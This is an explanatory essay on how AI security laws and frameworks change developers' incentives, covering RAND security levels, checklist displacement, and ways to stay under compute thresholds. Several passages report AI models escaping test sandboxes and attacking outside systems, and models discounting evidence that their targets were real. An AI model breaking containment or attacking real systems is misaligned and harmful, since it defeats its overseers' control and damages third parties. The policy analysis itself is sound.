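# How AI Security Requirements Can Change Developers' Incentives in Unintended Ways

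## What AI security requirements ask for and how developers can respond

AI security requirements are legal duties, contract conditions and published commitments that require companies building AI models to protect those models from theft and tampering, test them for dangerous uses and report security incidents. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable available at the time. A requirement changes what a company gains or loses from its choices, and it can encourage responses that were not intended. For example, a company may complete the paperwork without protecting its models, or arrange its business so that the rule never applies. How likely this is depends on what the rule requires and the consequences of breaking it.

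### What needs protecting, and from whom

The main asset to protect is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter it without being monitored by the developer. A thief also avoids the cost of training. According to figures collected by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Training data, source code and the architecture (the design of the network) matter too. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard. A file of several terabytes is hard to smuggle out, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture.

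Weights also have to be in several places. RAND lists five environments to secure: training, research on trained models, internal deployment (the company's own use), the public service that customers reach over the internet, and copies that other organisations run on their own machines. It also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a weakness elsewhere, so guarding a training cluster well does little good if a researcher keeps a second copy somewhere less secure.

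Test environments need protection for a different reason, which is that a model being tested can break out and attack other systems. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

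RAND grades protection by the strongest attacker a system would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attackers | Weights on servers only, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, company insiders | Interfaces that make copying weights hard, two independent security layers |
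| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production, eight layers |

The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the low end of this scale but disagreed about the high end. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder one of the most capable states if it had made the theft a priority. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in mid-2024 and warned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

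### Why developers may spend too little unprompted

Developers have good reason to guard their model weights, which are probably the most valuable thing they own, and the big developers have the money and engineers to do it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, give this as the case against government intervention, and it is a decent case. But the incentive is weaker than it should be, because much of the harm from a stolen or misused model would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people other than the developer.

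Suppose a theft would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *E*. The developer keeps adding security until the last dollar spent lowers its own expected loss by one dollar. That same dollar lowers the total expected loss by 1 + *E*/*L* dollars. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and outsiders $9 billion, then at the point where the developer sensibly stops, spending one more dollar would still lower the total expected loss by $10.

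Under this argument, even careful, well-meaning developers would spend something on security, but too little, and the shortfall would grow with the share of harm that falls on people outside the company. Theft by a commercial rival hurts the developer a great deal, so the shortfall there may be modest. Theft by a group that wants help with a weapon might lead to deaths while barely reducing the developer's sales.

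Competition can widen the gap. Mitch and colleagues point out that protection slows development, so a developer may hold back on security if it believes its peers are doing the same. They add that former employees of frontier developers have described this kind of lax approach.

For AI, this is still an argument supported by some testimony. Nobody has a good estimate of *E*, and there is little precedent for a private company's AI security lapse causing great harm to society. The evidence is stronger in other industries. Power companies that underinvested put the whole grid at risk, and the sector adopted common rules after repeated disruptions. The federal government set security standards for chemical plants partly because more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site.

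### The requirements as of December 2026

| Requirement | Whom it binds | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heavier duties on large ones | Training compute above 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Compute and revenue lines close to California's | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
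| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US voluntary framework | Developers that take part | The approaching release of a top model | None published |
| Procurement conditions | Companies that sell to government | A contract, or sensitive data held under one | Loss of the contract or authorisation |
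| Company frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Usually a measured capability | None of their own |

Under California's SB 53, large developers choose their own security goals and the state holds them to those goals. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety and security framework covering ten topics, including how it secures unreleased weights against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute specifies no control or security level, so it is not a prescriptive requirement, which would name the control to install, and not quite an outcome-based one, which would name the result to achieve.

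SB 53 deliberately follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it.

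Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the duty is narrow, and a theft of weights qualifies only once it has harmed someone. The July breakouts did not trigger the duty, according to The Next Web, but OpenAI disclosed its own incident anyway. OpenAI had declined to support the bill until after the governor signed it, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

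California adopted further AI measures alongside SB 53 in the autumn. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from performing the audits it covers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a verification law like SB 813, alongside Connecticut and Virginia. On 18 September, the governor signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents defeating their developers' security protocols. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order directs state agencies to draft new safety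 rules, including a "kill switch" of the kind Newsom vetoed in 2024. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards. SB 53's definitions may also change, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter until Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, as a condition of signing it in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has passed a similar law.

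The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is an optional way to show compliance, and its security section requires signatories to state which attackers, including insiders, their protections should stop. Meta declined to sign the code, but it must still comply with the Act. As adopted, the Act lets the European Commission fine these providers from August 2026.

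A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

Procurement conditions are older and more specific. Mitch and colleagues describe a clause that requires defence contractors holding certain defence information to meet set cybersecurity standards, and FedRAMP, a programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. A developer with no government customers can ignore both.

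Company frameworks differ considerably in the thresholds they use and the controls they promise. There is some evidence that they change what companies do. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections after it could not rule out that a new Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons, and Google did the same when a Gemini model approached the company's threshold for assisting cyberattacks. In both cases a capability threshold led to extra protection, as intended. However, the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot judge from it how well the new protections would hold.

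### How voluntary rules come to bind

The voluntary schemes overlap with the laws in practice, although the table makes them look separate. SB 53 fines a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so a commitment that a company once made voluntarily can now cost it $1 million. The risk of a fine gives companies some reason to keep their commitments, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to cut them back.

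A less noticed clause of SB 53 does something similar with federal guidance. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as equivalent to the state's rules. A developer that declares it will follow the document then meets the state's reporting duty by doing so, and breaks state law if it falls short. This applies even if the document isn't binding under federal law.

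The electricity industry moved from voluntary standards to mandatory ones. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry created a body to promote voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the body had no legal power to enforce them. It eventually lobbied for that power, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

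A scheme can also be formally voluntary while the government has leverage over developers who decline. The June 2026 order disclaims any licensing requirement, yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Developers deciding whether to volunteer presumably noticed the forced withdrawal. An October 2026 Lawfare article on the administration's "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" treats the order and the export controls together as licensing in practice.

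Mitch and colleagues judge that both compliance and the burden on industry would be highest under a government mandate and lowest under self-regulation. They could not say which kind of regime produces the best security, because they found too little public data on how well companies protect themselves under regulation.

### Four responses and the costs that decide between them

A developer can comply in substance, by putting in protection that does the job. It can comply in form, producing the documents and controls an inspector looks for without much effect on an attacker's chances. It can avoid the trigger, for instance by training just under a compute line. Or it can conceal what it would have to report. The same company may well do different things about different duties. (It can also try to change the rule, as OpenAI has done in both directions.)

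Which response a developer chooses depends on what each one costs. In an invented example, real protection costs a developer $60 million and lowers its own expected losses by $20 million, for a net cost of $40 million. Paper compliance costs $5 million plus the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Avoiding the trigger costs $100 million in lost business.

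Under a $1 million fine, paper compliance costs at most $6 million for a single violation, even if the state is certain to notice. That is far less than the $40 million cost of real protection. If the fine is instead 3% of turnover and the developer takes in $20 billion a year, the maximum fine is $600 million. A one-in-ten chance of paying it adds $60 million to the expected cost of paper compliance, which makes real protection the cheapest option.

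But if avoiding the trigger costs only $30 million, the larger fine leads the developer to do that instead. A higher penalty makes paper compliance less attractive, but the developer then picks the next cheapest option, which may not be the one the legislature intended.

A developer's incentive to conceal problems likewise depends on how hard they are to hide and how likely they are to be exposed. SB 53 aims to raise the chance of exposure. It forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a substantial danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

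This calculation uses assumed numbers and leaves out other incentives, such as reputation, customers who ask about security, and the prospect of a tougher law next year. OpenAI disclosed the July breakout even though no disclosure rule required it to, so the statutory fine is clearly not the only thing that influences developers. But the calculation does show that a $1 million fine alone cannot get developers to meet a demanding security requirement.

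A large fine also does little if nobody checks compliance. For example, Mitch and colleagues report that the office enforcing American health privacy law lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. California seems aware of this problem. Although the legislature removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, the attorney general later announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

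Paper compliance does not always involve bad faith. In the payment card industry, independent tests found that some of the scanning tools used to verify compliance missed known vulnerabilities. As a result, companies with serious weaknesses received certificates, which some of them may have believed were accurate.

### Compliance costs and unintended effects

Security is expensive and often annoying, but complaints about that do not show that a requirement has had unintended effects. An ordinary compliance cost is what a developer spends or gives up to do what a rule requires. RAND's SL4 measures would slow researchers down, and its experts disagreed most about the measures at SL4 and SL5 that reduce productivity and collaboration. If a rule required SL4 and research slowed as a result, the slowdown would be an ordinary compliance cost. The protection might not be worth the slowdown, but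 the developer would still be doing what the rule intended.

An unintended effect of a rule is a change in behavior that the rule rewards but that doesn't serve its purpose, or works against it. For example, a security team might stop searching for insider threats to gather evidence for an auditor, which would improve the company's audit but make the company less secure. We can identify such effects by asking whether the people who wrote the rule would see the behavior as a sign that it was working.

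Some cases pass or fail the test depending on who sets the purpose. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards may favour rich companies and keep small ones out of the market. Someone who wants fewer organisations to hold dangerous weights might welcome that, but someone who wants competition among developers would not. If a statute has no provisions on market structure, both could claim that it worked as planned.

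## Checklists: when audited controls displace other security work

Auditors usually compare what a company has done with a list. They can easily check whether staff log in with two-factor authentication, but it is much harder to check whether anyone spent last month looking for an engineer who was copying files without a reason. A rule that rewards only the easily checked work could make a company easier to steal from, depending on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people and how attackers choose their way in.

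### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for a measured task gets more of it done, but it also discourages unmeasured work, because the employee could spend the same hours earning the bonus. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to drill the tested skills and skip untested ones, such as essay writing.

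The model explains why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have a good objective measure of output and their staff would respond strongly to a bonus. With a bonus, staff would do more of the measured work, but they might neglect unmeasured work that is worth more to the employer than the gain. A regulator is in much the same position as the employer, with the developer as the employee.

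Suppose a developer puts effort *a* into controls that an auditor checks and effort *b* into the rest of its security work, such as hunting for intruders or finding out who still has an old copy of the weights. Each unit of either is worth 3 to the developer. The total cost is *a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *ab*/2. The squared terms mean that each additional unit of either kind of work costs more than the last. The *ab*/2 term represents competition for staff, because another unit of *b* costs more when more people are busy with *a*.

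The developer adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. The last unit of *a* costs *a* + *b*/2, and the last unit of *b* costs *b* + *a*/2. Without a rule, both costs must equal 3, so *a* = *b* = 2.

Now a rule adds 1.5 to the reward for *a*, perhaps because the developer avoids a fine. The conditions become *a* + *b*/2 = 4.5 and *b* + *a*/2 = 3, which give *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. The developer has doubled its audited work and halved the rest, and its total security cost has risen from 6 to 10.5.

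If attackers use the weakest route, security equals the smaller of the two efforts, and the rule has cut it from 2 to 1. If the two efforts add up, the rule has raised security from 4 to 5.

The displacement comes entirely from the *ab*/2 term. Changing that term changes the result:

| Relation between the two kinds of work | Last term of the cost | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
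| They compete for staff | + *ab*/2 | *a* = 2, *b* = 2 | *a* = 4, *b* = 1 |
| They don't affect each other | None | *a* = 3, *b* = 3 | *a* = 4.5, *b* = 3 |
| Each makes the other cheaper | − *ab*/2 | *a* = 6, *b* = 6 | *a* = 8, *b* = 7 |

Comparisons are meaningful only within a row, because the rows have different costs. The bottom row is plausible. When a company has to list every machine on its network for an auditor, the list also makes it easier to find machines that shouldn't be there.

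### Which measure fits the theft of weights

For weight theft, the weakest route is usually the better measure of security, because a thief needs only one of RAND's 38 methods to work. A state intelligence service has the resources to try several, and it only has to obtain one complete copy of the weights.

But attackers don't always know which route is weakest. An opportunist who picks one roughly at random faces the average level of protection, which in the example rises from 2 to 2.5. Extra effort on either of two controls also helps when an attacker must get past both on the same route. For example, a thief who gets past a login may still have to move terabytes through a connection that limits how fast data can leave.

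So the same checklist could make a developer safer against amateurs but less safe against a capable state. Unlike amateurs, the state can search for the neglected route, and it would probably do more harm if it succeeded. Anyone writing a rule with such attackers in mind should therefore worry about the fall from 2 to 1, even if there are fewer minor incidents.

### Do audits and other security work compete for staff?

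Audits take a lot of time. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) worked with organisations that have to follow American security standards. One organisation had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance alone. An expert on the electric grid told them that power companies often spend a year preparing for an audit. An assessor for the payment card industry described companies that assign one or two people to prepare full time for 30 to 40 days beforehand, so that they finish their repairs just before the inspection.

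New York City's Cyber Command had five employees and three consultants who worked only on compliance. Even so, preparing for a visit by three auditors in early 2018 occupied the compliance team and several technicians for about four months. A separate compliance department reduces the competition for staff between audits and other security work, but it did not eliminate it in this case.

These figures show the resources that audits use, but not what the technicians would otherwise have done with the four months, which might have been useless.

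Some evidence also points against a strong displacement effect. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 security professionals in six essential sectors, and 37 said their organisations went beyond what they understood the rules to require. Common additions included multifactor authentication, regular reviews of who has access to what, and hunting for intruders. Only 10 thought compliance programmes were enough to establish even baseline security. In the example's terms, *b* is clearly above zero in most of these organisations, but the survey can't show whether it would have been higher without the audits. The researchers also recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, and people proud of their security may be more willing to answer.

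Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off at an AI developer, so the effect is a prediction of the model that evidence from other industries makes plausible. Frontier developers can afford to hire more security staff, which should weaken the effect. But presumably few security engineers also understand large training clusters, and a developer that needs such engineers for an audit next month can't train more of them by then.

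### Standards that reward worse security

The items on a checklist can also do harm. In their 2020 study, Stevens and colleagues had six researchers audit three standards line by line, assuming that an organisation did exactly what the text required. This assumption was reasonable to test because all four outside experts they consulted had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST, the US standards agency, insisted that compliance programmes were never intended to be used that way.

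The researchers found 148 security concerns and asked the experts about 49 of them, giving priority to the serious ones. "Confirmed" means the expert had seen the problem in practice, and "plausible" means it could occur elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
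| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

About two-thirds of the concerns were about incomplete or ambiguous instructions in the standard. For example, the card standard required companies to fix weaknesses found in a penetration test, but it didn't specify how soon or who was responsible.

A few provisions went further and gave companies a reason to do worse. The tax standard required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. Two sections of the card standard added audit checks only for companies that had installed certain monitoring tools, so a company without the tools had nothing to fail. (The researchers rated this a low risk, because those particular tools mattered little.)

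The grid standard produced the example closest to the multitask model. It required facilities to keep 90 days of logs, although skilled intruders can stay in a network for years. Sending the logs to a separate server would solve this, but the grid expert said most operators were unwilling to do it, partly because the server would be another device they might be fined for. Fines could reach $1 million a day. If this is right, the penalty for failing the checklist discouraged a useful measure that wasn't on it. This is one expert's account, though, and he also mentioned a security reason for not adding a server, since every extra device gives attackers something else to exploit.

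A checklist's scope matters as much as its requirements. The version of the card standard that the researchers read applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass with no protection anywhere else. An AI rule that covered the training cluster but not the office network next to it would have the same flaw. The group revising the card standard extended it to the whole network after learning of the problem. Almost half of the concerns with the tax authority's standard were in a section copied from old NIST guidance, which NIST had since updated twice. The researchers contacted the authority nine times over three months but received only automated replies.

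I would not reject standards in general because of the 148 concerns, since the researchers looked for what the lists missed and did not estimate what the lists prevented. They also read each document on its own. The grid expert found this hard to accept because other grid standards covered some of the gaps. Similarly, New York had added protections that the tax standard did not require. The retailer Target passed its card audit in September 2013 and suffered a massive data breach that November, which shows that a certified company can be breached but not that certification made a breach more likely.

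### What happened to hospitals' data

Evidence from American hospitals comes closer to a measurement, because researchers can compare the hospitals' security practices with their later breaches. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied hospitals that attested to meeting "meaningful use" standards, part of a federal program meant to spread electronic health records and draw attention to protecting patient data. They matched these hospitals with similar ones that had not attested and compared how the number of breaches changed in each group.

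The results depended on the type of breach. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff increased at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by staff.

The early increase in accidents could have happened because people were learning a new records system or because preparing to attest distracted them from everyday care. The later fall fits the first explanation better. The lack of a link with malicious insiders is more worrying for AI, because they are among the attackers a frontier developer most needs to stop. The scheme seems to have helped against outsiders but had no visible effect on insiders.

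Encryption exemptions in data-breach laws offer a simpler test, because they are in effect a checklist with one item. Many American states require companies to tell customers when their data has been breached, and many of those laws exempt encrypted data, in some cases even if the thief also has the key. Such an exemption is a safe harbour, a rule that spares a company a legal burden if it meets a stated condition.

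Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In an average year, 1.9% of hospitals had a breach that became public. Hospitals with encryption software were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one (95% confidence interval: 0.14 to 0.65 points). Lost equipment was more common at these hospitals, and fraud was too, though its estimated increase was tiny. Theft was about as common as elsewhere.

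Hospitals with more to lose may be more likely to encrypt, so Miller and Tucker controlled for size, finances and computer systems, and then used the state exemptions. An exemption gives a hospital an extra reason to buy encryption software that is unrelated to how careless its staff are. Encryption was still associated with more breaches. In states whose breach laws had an exemption but didn't apply to hospitals, hospitals were no quicker to adopt encryption, which suggests that the exemptions themselves drove the purchases elsewhere.

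It is less clear why encryption would lead to more breaches. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff take less care of a laptop they believe is safe, or that hospitals become lax about who can see data internally, but they call this speculative. They describe a nurse in Detroit whose stolen laptop held the records of 28,400 patients. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

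The study has other weaknesses. Volunteers collected the breach data, largely from the news, and the survey of hospitals recorded only whether they used encryption at all. A lost laptop that nobody can decrypt may do little harm, so more publicised losses do not necessarily mean more damage. Still, the study found no sign that hospitals with encryption had fewer public breaches, and the exemptions seem to have led many of them to buy it.

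Other hospital research has mixed results. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security in those with mature security operations. But in an earlier hospital study, they found that prevention and audit policies had a larger effect together than either had alone. That resembles the bottom row of the first table, where each kind of work makes the other more worthwhile.

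### Would outcome-based rules avoid the problem?

If listing required controls distorts companies' efforts, a regulator could instead specify the result and let each company decide how to achieve it. Mitch and colleagues compared the two approaches in case studies of American security regimes, including those for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, defence contractors and health records. They also reviewed the literature and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025, though few interviewees currently worked at AI labs.

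One security expert repeated a common complaint about prescriptive rules, that organisations treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have completed the steps. Rigid rules can also be wrong for a particular site. Requiring a fence around dangerous chemicals makes sense for a factory, but much less sense for one laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling access to the building would do more good.

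A security manager who worked under the rules for classified information said they were easier to understand and comply with because they left little room for interpretation. Clear rules are also easier to enforce, since an inspector has less to argue about. With a flexible rule, a company can use its discretion to underinvest, and someone has to judge whether its plan is good enough. Smaller health care providers struggled even to complete the risk assessments that American health privacy law requires.

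Many regimes mix the two. The chemical programme applied only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous substances. It set 18 outcomes for those sites but let each choose its own methods. An independent review in 2020 found that, despite this flexibility, the government had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years.

In the multitask model, an outcome-based rule would help if the regulator could add 1.5 to the reward for *b* as well as *a*. The developer would then choose *a* = *b* = 3, and the weakest route would improve from 2 to 3. But the problem arose because nobody could measure *b*. Thefts of weights are too rare to use for scoring developers, and a successful one may go unnoticed. In practice the regulator reads the developer's security plan, so the developer is rewarded for writing a convincing one. SB 53 has this weakness too, because it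 lets large developers write the checklist themselves.

Mitch and colleagues could not rank whole regimes because public data was scarce, and for the same reason it is unclear which type of rule produces better security. The interviews help explain how each type can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does.

### When a checklist raises a low floor

All of this assumes that the developer was doing a reasonable job on security before it had a checklist. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent failures in AI testing show otherwise. In Thallam's view, models got out of their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic because the environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted their developers, and cybersecurity standards that have existed for years would have prevented the failures.

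Anthropic's account of its incidents, published in September, partly supports this. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although the company had told the models that they were in a simulation. Routine checks are meant to catch that kind of mistake. But Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and a standard for network settings would not correct that behavior.

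Thallam's claim is about what would have happened, so nobody can test it directly. It seems quite plausible to me, though, partly because basic failures are common in companies that nobody checks. Mitch and colleagues write that the US Department of Defense once let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The contractors had already agreed to meet requirements for both, and the department later made many of them undergo outside assessments.

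The multitask model fits this case if we change one number. Suppose the developer values a unit of the audited controls at only 1.5, perhaps because its engineers find them tedious, and still values the other work at 3. Without a rule, it chooses *a* = 0 and *b* = 3, so it hunts for sophisticated intruders but leaves a test machine connected to the internet. The same rule as before, which adds 1.5 to the reward for *a*, now leads it to choose *a* = *b* = 2. The developer does a third less of the other work, but its weakest route improves from 0 to 2.

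So a checklist helps most when it covers things a company has neglected, and it is more likely to do harm when it covers things the company already does well. Both can be true of one developer, which might protect its weights carefully but neglect its test environments. The size of the reward matters too. If the rule adds 3 instead of 1.5, this same developer chooses *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, and loses half the improvement in its weakest route.

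## Thresholds: staying below the line where duties begin

If the duty to follow the checklist starts at a threshold, a developer can avoid it entirely by staying below that threshold. A company just under the threshold may escape the whole duty that a company just over it takes on, so a small change of plan can save a lot of money. The company can stop short of the threshold, split its activity into parts that each fall below it, or reclassify the activity as something the rule doesn't cover.

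### Who stops short

Suppose a rule applies to models above size 9, in arbitrary units, and complying costs 4. A developer that wants a larger model, of size *x*, can avoid the rule by stopping just below the line. It then loses (*x* − 9)² because the model is smaller than it wanted. The loss grows with the square of the reduction, so it is very small for a slight reduction but large for a big one.

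A developer does better by stopping short when (*x* − 9)² is less than 4, that is, when *x* is below 11. A developer that wanted size 10 loses 1 by stopping and saves 4. One that wanted size 12 would lose 9, so it trains at 12 and complies. Nobody trains a model between 9 and 11, because the developers who would have done so now stop just under the line. Researchers can look for this cluster below the line and gap above it in real data.

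The biggest developers comply in this example, but more developers stop short of the threshold if avoidance gets easier. If a new technique recovers three-quarters of what a developer loses by stopping short, the loss falls to (*x* − 9)²/4, and every developer up to size 13 stops short.

If the duty instead rises gradually, costing 1 for each unit of size above 9, it reaches the old cost of 4 at size 13. A developer that cuts a model to *d* below the preferred size loses *d*², so cutting slightly further loses another 2*d* per unit of size but saves 1. The developer stops cutting at *d* = 0.5. Only developers that prefer sizes between 9 and 9.5 still stay at 9.

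| Preferred size | With a fixed duty of 4 | With a gradual duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | Stops below 9, exempt | Stops at 9, exempt |
| 10 | Stops below 9, exempt | Trains at 9.5, duty costs 0.5 |
| 10.8 | Stops below 9, exempt | Trains at 10.3, duty costs 1.3 |
| 12 | Trains at 12, duty costs 4 | Trains at 11.5, duty costs 2.5 |
| 14 | Trains at 14, duty costs 4 | Trains at 13.5, duty costs 4.5 |

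The range of developers that avoid the duties is a quarter as wide as before. But every larger developer makes its model half a unit smaller, and those just above the threshold do very little for security.

Some protections also can't be scaled down, since half an isolated network is of little use. A regulator can instead require such protections one at a time, at successive thresholds. If four duties cost 1 each and start at sizes 9, 11, 13 and 15, only developers that prefer sizes between 9 and 10 avoid all four. Others will stop just under a later threshold but still carry the earlier duties. Mitch and colleagues sketch a regime of this kind for AI, in which developers register their models and the regulator assigns each model to a tier by risk.

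Another option is to make the line less dependable. If a developer that stops short still has a 50% chance of being covered, stopping saves only 2 on average, and the group that stops short shrinks to those between 9 and about 10.4. The EU's AI Act works somewhat like this. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the regulator can also consider other evidence, such as test results or whether a model has 10,000 registered business users, and how a scientific panel can alert the regulator to risky models below the compute line.

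### The triggers in use

Bommasani and colleagues compare triggers by when a developer knows the number, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it. (Some duties start at public release instead, which gives developers a reason to keep models internal.)

| Trigger | Where it applies | When the developer knows | Who else can check | Ways to stay under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
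| Training compute | EU (10^25), California (10^26) | Before training | Data centre operators, in part | Distillation, more compute per answer, splitting the count |
| Revenue | California, New York | After the accounts close | Financial auditors | Separate companies, late sales |
| Measured capability | Most company frameworks | After training | Outside testers with access | Weak tests |

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because they give early warning. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, and by then someone may have stolen it.

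But compute is only a stand-in for capability, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to get similar capability with less compute. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, usually larger. The paper estimates that distillation and similar kinds of reuse can cut training compute by up to about ten times. A model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 operations might then need only 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. The developer may already have duties because of the larger model if it built that model too, but it may have none if another company did.

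A developer can also enlarge a small trained model instead of training a large one from scratch, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute. Another option is to fine-tune a model, or train it further on selected data. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised performance by about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. They thought it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, which has since been revoked. California's SB 53 does count it. All these savings are rough estimates because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

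Developers can reduce training compute the most by using more compute after training, while the model is answering a question. The model can attempt a problem many times or reason about it for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's rules, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging approach, and found that none imposed a duty based on this kind of compute.

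This method of avoiding a rule is expensive, though, because the developer pays again for every answer. A company with millions of users would probably rather train the bigger model and comply. The method makes more sense for someone with a few valuable questions, such as how to break into a particular network, and the rule may have been written to address such uses.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute per answer. With equal weights, a hundredfold cut in training compute and a hundredfold increase in compute per answer would cancel out. This measure would be hard to apply because nobody knows before training how much compute users will use, and the company that runs a model may not be the one that trained it. The paper also mentions a cruder kind of avoidance, in which a developer claims that its compute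 was spread over several models or that much of it contributed nothing to the final model.

An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have included efficient models trained with less compute, but developers would have had to guess before training whether the law applied to them. The final bill instead used a compute threshold combined with a training cost of $100 million.

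People also disagree about which way a compute threshold should move. Belfield describes it as meant to rise over time, so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A threshold that rises with the largest models limits the burden on other developers, but it stops covering a dangerous capability once smaller models can reach it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as a first screen for developers that deserve a closer look.

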